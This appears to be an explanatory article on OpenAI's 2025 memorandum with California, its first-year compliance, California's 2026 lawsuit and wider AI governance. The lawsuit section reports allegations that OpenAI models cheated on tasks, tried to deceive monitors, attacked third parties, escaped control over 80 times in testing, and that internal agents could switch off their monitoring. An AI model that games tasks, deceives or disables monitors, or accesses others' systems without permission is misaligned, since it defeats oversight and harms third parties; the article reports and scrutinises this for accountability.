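OpenAI began as a charity in 2015 and later put its business into a subsidiary. To attract investors, it proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider society's interests as well as its shareholders'. Under the first version of the plan, the charity would have stopped overseeing the business.

State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed those of California and Delaware not to object to its recapitalization. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Both states secured similar commitments from OpenAI. California's are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which the state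 and OpenAI signed on 27 October 2025.

The table lists its 28 terms. In it, "the foundation" is the charity and "the company" is the business. Most of the last column comes from Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that considers the restructuring a major loss for the public. The column describes the position in early September 2026, except for the November lawsuit and the appointment of Paul Christiano, which comes from *OpenAI Report Card*.

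| Term | What the parties agreed | What happened in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both headquarters stay in California | Kept |
| 2 | The foundation controls the company and alone appoints its directors | In place |
| 3 | Both have the same mission | No announced change |
| 4 | The company publishes the OpenAI Charter, its statement of principles | Still online |
| 5–6 | The foundation's directors serve its mission, and it pursues its charitable purpose | No known breach |
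| 7 | The company needs the foundation's written approval for six kinds of major change | No known case |
| 8 | On safety and security, the company's directors consider only the mission | In the company's charter, but critics question compliance |
| 9 | The foundation's safety committee can approve or block the company's safety decisions | Committee exists; contract unpublished |
| 10 | The committee's chair stays off the company's board but can attend its meetings | Zico Kolter remains chair |
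| 11 | The committee can halt a release | It formally requested two delays |
| 12 | OpenAI keeps reducing risks to teenagers and others | New protections, but lawsuits call them inadequate |
| 13 | The company gives the foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs | Contract unpublished; no known staff for safety oversight |
| 14 | Within a year, a second director sits only on the foundation's board | Paul Christiano joined on 9 September |
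| 15 | Most of the company's directors are independent | Only Altman is a manager, but critics point to others' business ties |
| 16 | The company has conflict-of-interest rules and three committees of independent directors | No public confirmation |
| 17 | The company reports publicly on its mission at least once a year | No report yet |
| 18 | Senior people meet the attorney general's office regularly | Nothing public |
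| 19–20 | The foundation gives 21 days' notice of changes such as a sale of control, and pays for the state's review | No known case |
| 21 | Directors on both boards have yearly training in their duties | No public confirmation |
| 22–23 | The attorney general doesn't object to the restructuring, and other cases are unaffected | He didn't object, but sued over other matters in November |
| 24–28 | A San Francisco court settles disputes, neither side can end the agreement alone, and the state reserves its rights | No known dispute under the agreement |

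Term 14 is specific, dated and easy to observe, and OpenAI met it about six weeks early by appointing Christiano, who has a background in AI safety. *OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum, because nine of the foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards. But OpenAI had agreed only to that minimum, so the criticism applies to the agreement rather than to OpenAI's compliance with it.

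Term 8 matters more and is much harder to check, because it concerns what directors think about when making decisions. Not For Private Gain lists it as potentially broken because of the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. Those incidents suggest poor safety decisions, but directors can make a poor decision without thinking about profit. Outsiders would need minutes, emails or testimony to find out whether the directors had considered it.

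Testimony has already provided some evidence on term 11. Elon Musk sued Altman and OpenAI, alleging that they had betrayed the charity's mission. At the trial in May 2026, Kolter testified that his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that nobody had resisted. This is useful evidence that the committee has some influence, although he gave few details for outsiders to judge how much the delays cost. It became public through a rival's lawsuit, not OpenAI's own reporting.

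The same trial exposed possible conflicts of interest. About two months after signing the agreement, OpenAI made a $20 billion deal with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. Their shareholdings don't prove the deal was bad for OpenAI. But the agreement lets the company's own board decide which directors count as independent, so a director could meet term 15 even if a sceptical outsider wouldn't consider them independent.

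Critics also accuse OpenAI of removing safety from its mission as part of the restructuring. The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission* (2026) found the change in a tax form covering 2024, before the agreement existed. The agreement protects the mission in the foundation's certificate of incorporation, so the tax form's new wording doesn't by itself break term 3. It is still reasonable to ask why OpenAI changed it.

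If OpenAI breaks a term, the attorney general can go to court, but the agreement doesn't set a fine. A judge could quite easily order OpenAI to publish a report or appoint a director, but an order that directors stop thinking about shareholders would be much harder to enforce.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls it the first lawsuit by a state over cyberattacks by AI agents. The complaint names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, which the foundation controls. It also leaves room for 100 defendants whom the state hasn't yet identified.

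According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), California makes two claims. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about how safely it developed and tested its models, and that it let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. California would have to show that the statements were likely to deceive the public, but not that anyone relied on them.

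The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a legal category for conduct that unreasonably harms a whole community. California argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. This claim doesn't depend on anything OpenAI said.

In both claims, the state is relying on broad laws that existed long before frontier AI, rather than claiming breach of the October 2025 agreement or using SB 53 directly. These broad laws give the state more remedies but also leave more for a judge to decide.

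The complaint contrasts OpenAI's assurances with its record. The Associated Press quotes its allegation that OpenAI "developed, trained and evaluated dangerous models" that cheat on tasks, try to deceive monitors and attack third parties. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the state this figure, which is higher than the company had disclosed publicly. The figure counts incidents in which the company reported losing control, not confirmed cyberattacks.

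California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. Bonta's office served a subpoena in September and says the full extent of the problem is unknown because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, objected that the state seemed to be singling the company out. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misbehaviour by its agents. He added that it had worked constructively with the attorney general and would continue to. The reports are public, so some of this is easy to confirm. But similar incidents at other companies don't settle whether OpenAI's statements were misleading. No court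 has ruled on any of the allegations.

The state wants a court to order safer testing, make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two named defendants would owe a total of only $400,000. The penalties could be far higher if it counted misleading statements to individual consumers. A California court counted violations that way in a case against Johnson & Johnson over its pelvic implants, and the company's penalty after appeal was about $302 million. But an order controlling how OpenAI tests its models could matter more to the company than the money.

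The lawsuit could also make companies less candid, because California uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it, including a report that agents inside the company could switch off their monitoring and a research paper on how more capable models are harder to supervise. Another developer's lawyers might reasonably advise it not to publish such things. The state could reduce this effect by seeking smaller penalties when a company reported a problem promptly. Voluntary disclosure also has limits, since the figure of more than 80 emerged only when OpenAI faced investigators who could demand answers.

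Other states have sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida's lawsuit of June 2026 accuses the company of hiding serious risks and suppressing internal warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Florida still has to prove these allegations. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state seeks up to $10,000 per violation and is suing Altman personally. Suing an executive may deter behaviour that suing only the company doesn't, because the executive can't escape the case by leaving the company before it pays.

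### A promise at the White House

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026, agreeing to have internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and nobody can sue a company just for breaking it.

The OpenAI agreement is much stronger than the accord, even without a fine, because it names a court and neither party can withdraw on its own. By contrast, if Meta, one of the six, never appointed an auditor, the accord itself would give the government no way to force it to.

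The accord could still have some indirect legal force. A company that falsely tells customers it has met the accord's terms may be deceiving them, and a false statement about managing catastrophic risk could break SB 53. But a company can avoid liability by describing its compliance vaguely or not at all. Some members of Congress want to go further and require independent security audits of the most powerful models.

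### Whether companies will promise less

If companies can be fined for breaking published promises, a sensible company may publish fewer. OpenAI seems to have done something like this. Its Preparedness Framework is voluntary, but in May 2026 it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the European code.

Not For Private Gain found that the second document was narrower and weaker than the Preparedness Framework. The older framework says OpenAI will stop further development when a model reaches a critical level of certain capabilities, but the new document contains no such commitment. The framework also commits OpenAI to working with outside evaluators, while the new document says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". The new document deals mainly with models released to the public, though the Hugging Face attack involved models that OpenAI was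 still testing.

The advocates think this casts serious doubt on OpenAI's commitment to the stronger rules. It may also be ordinary legal caution, since lawyers usually want an enforceable document to contain only what the company is certain it can do. Either way, OpenAI's best-known rules are not the ones the state can most easily enforce. For example, OpenAI said it would update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached a critical level, but in September it labeled its Astra model critical without having written the safeguards for that level. SB 53 probably wouldn't punish this, because the Preparedness Framework isn't the document OpenAI wrote to comply with the law.

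Moving a promise into a voluntary document still leaves some legal risk. If OpenAI falsely claimed to be following the Preparedness Framework, the FTC or a state could call that deceptive. The split between binding and voluntary commitments also lets outsiders see which rules the company is willing to be fined for breaking.

A law needn't let companies choose what to promise. California's SB 53 lists subjects that a company's framework must cover, such as dangerous capabilities, outside assessment and the security of model weights, but mostly leaves the company to decide how strict to be. The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, went further. It would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the act closer to SB 53.

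Fixed minimum rules can turn out to be mistaken, just as rigid promises can. This is easier to manage if the law sets the purpose of the rules and lets a competent agency update the details. A legal minimum may also become the most that any company does, though this is less worrying if companies would otherwise have promised even less.

### Anthropic's draft bill and the power of the states

Companies can also try to change which government makes the rules. Anthropic's draft federal bill, for example, would have stopped states from requiring incident reports, according to Rob Wiblin.

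There is a reasonable case for such a bill. An AI model released in California is available in all 50 states, and a developer could waste a lot of effort reporting the same incident under several sets of rules and deadlines. A federal law would also protect people in states that have no AI law of their own. OpenAI makes a related argument in its *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*, urging California to avoid duplicating or contradicting federal safety frameworks.

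This defence holds only if the federal rules are at least as strong as the ones they replace. So far states have passed the main American laws on frontier AI and brought the main lawsuits, while the White House has produced an agreement that nobody can enforce. If Congress barred states from requiring incident reports and imposed only a weak federal duty to report, companies would be less answerable than they are now. Congress could avoid this by setting a national minimum and letting states go further, though companies would still face different rules in different states.

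The episode is also evidence about Anthropic, whose chief executive has publicly asked for more legislation. A bill's text is better evidence of what a company wants than a general call for regulation. A private draft may be only an opening offer, but people couldn't have objected to the clause if they had never seen it.

Companies can also challenge state laws in court. In December 2025, xAI sued to block a different California law, which requires AI companies to reveal information about their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI's claim that the law is an unconstitutional "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime".

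Governments also abandon their commitments on AI. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the federal government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. A law is harder to undo than a presidential order, but it still has to be enforced. Only California's attorney general, an elected official, can enforce SB 53, and a future attorney general could choose never to do so.
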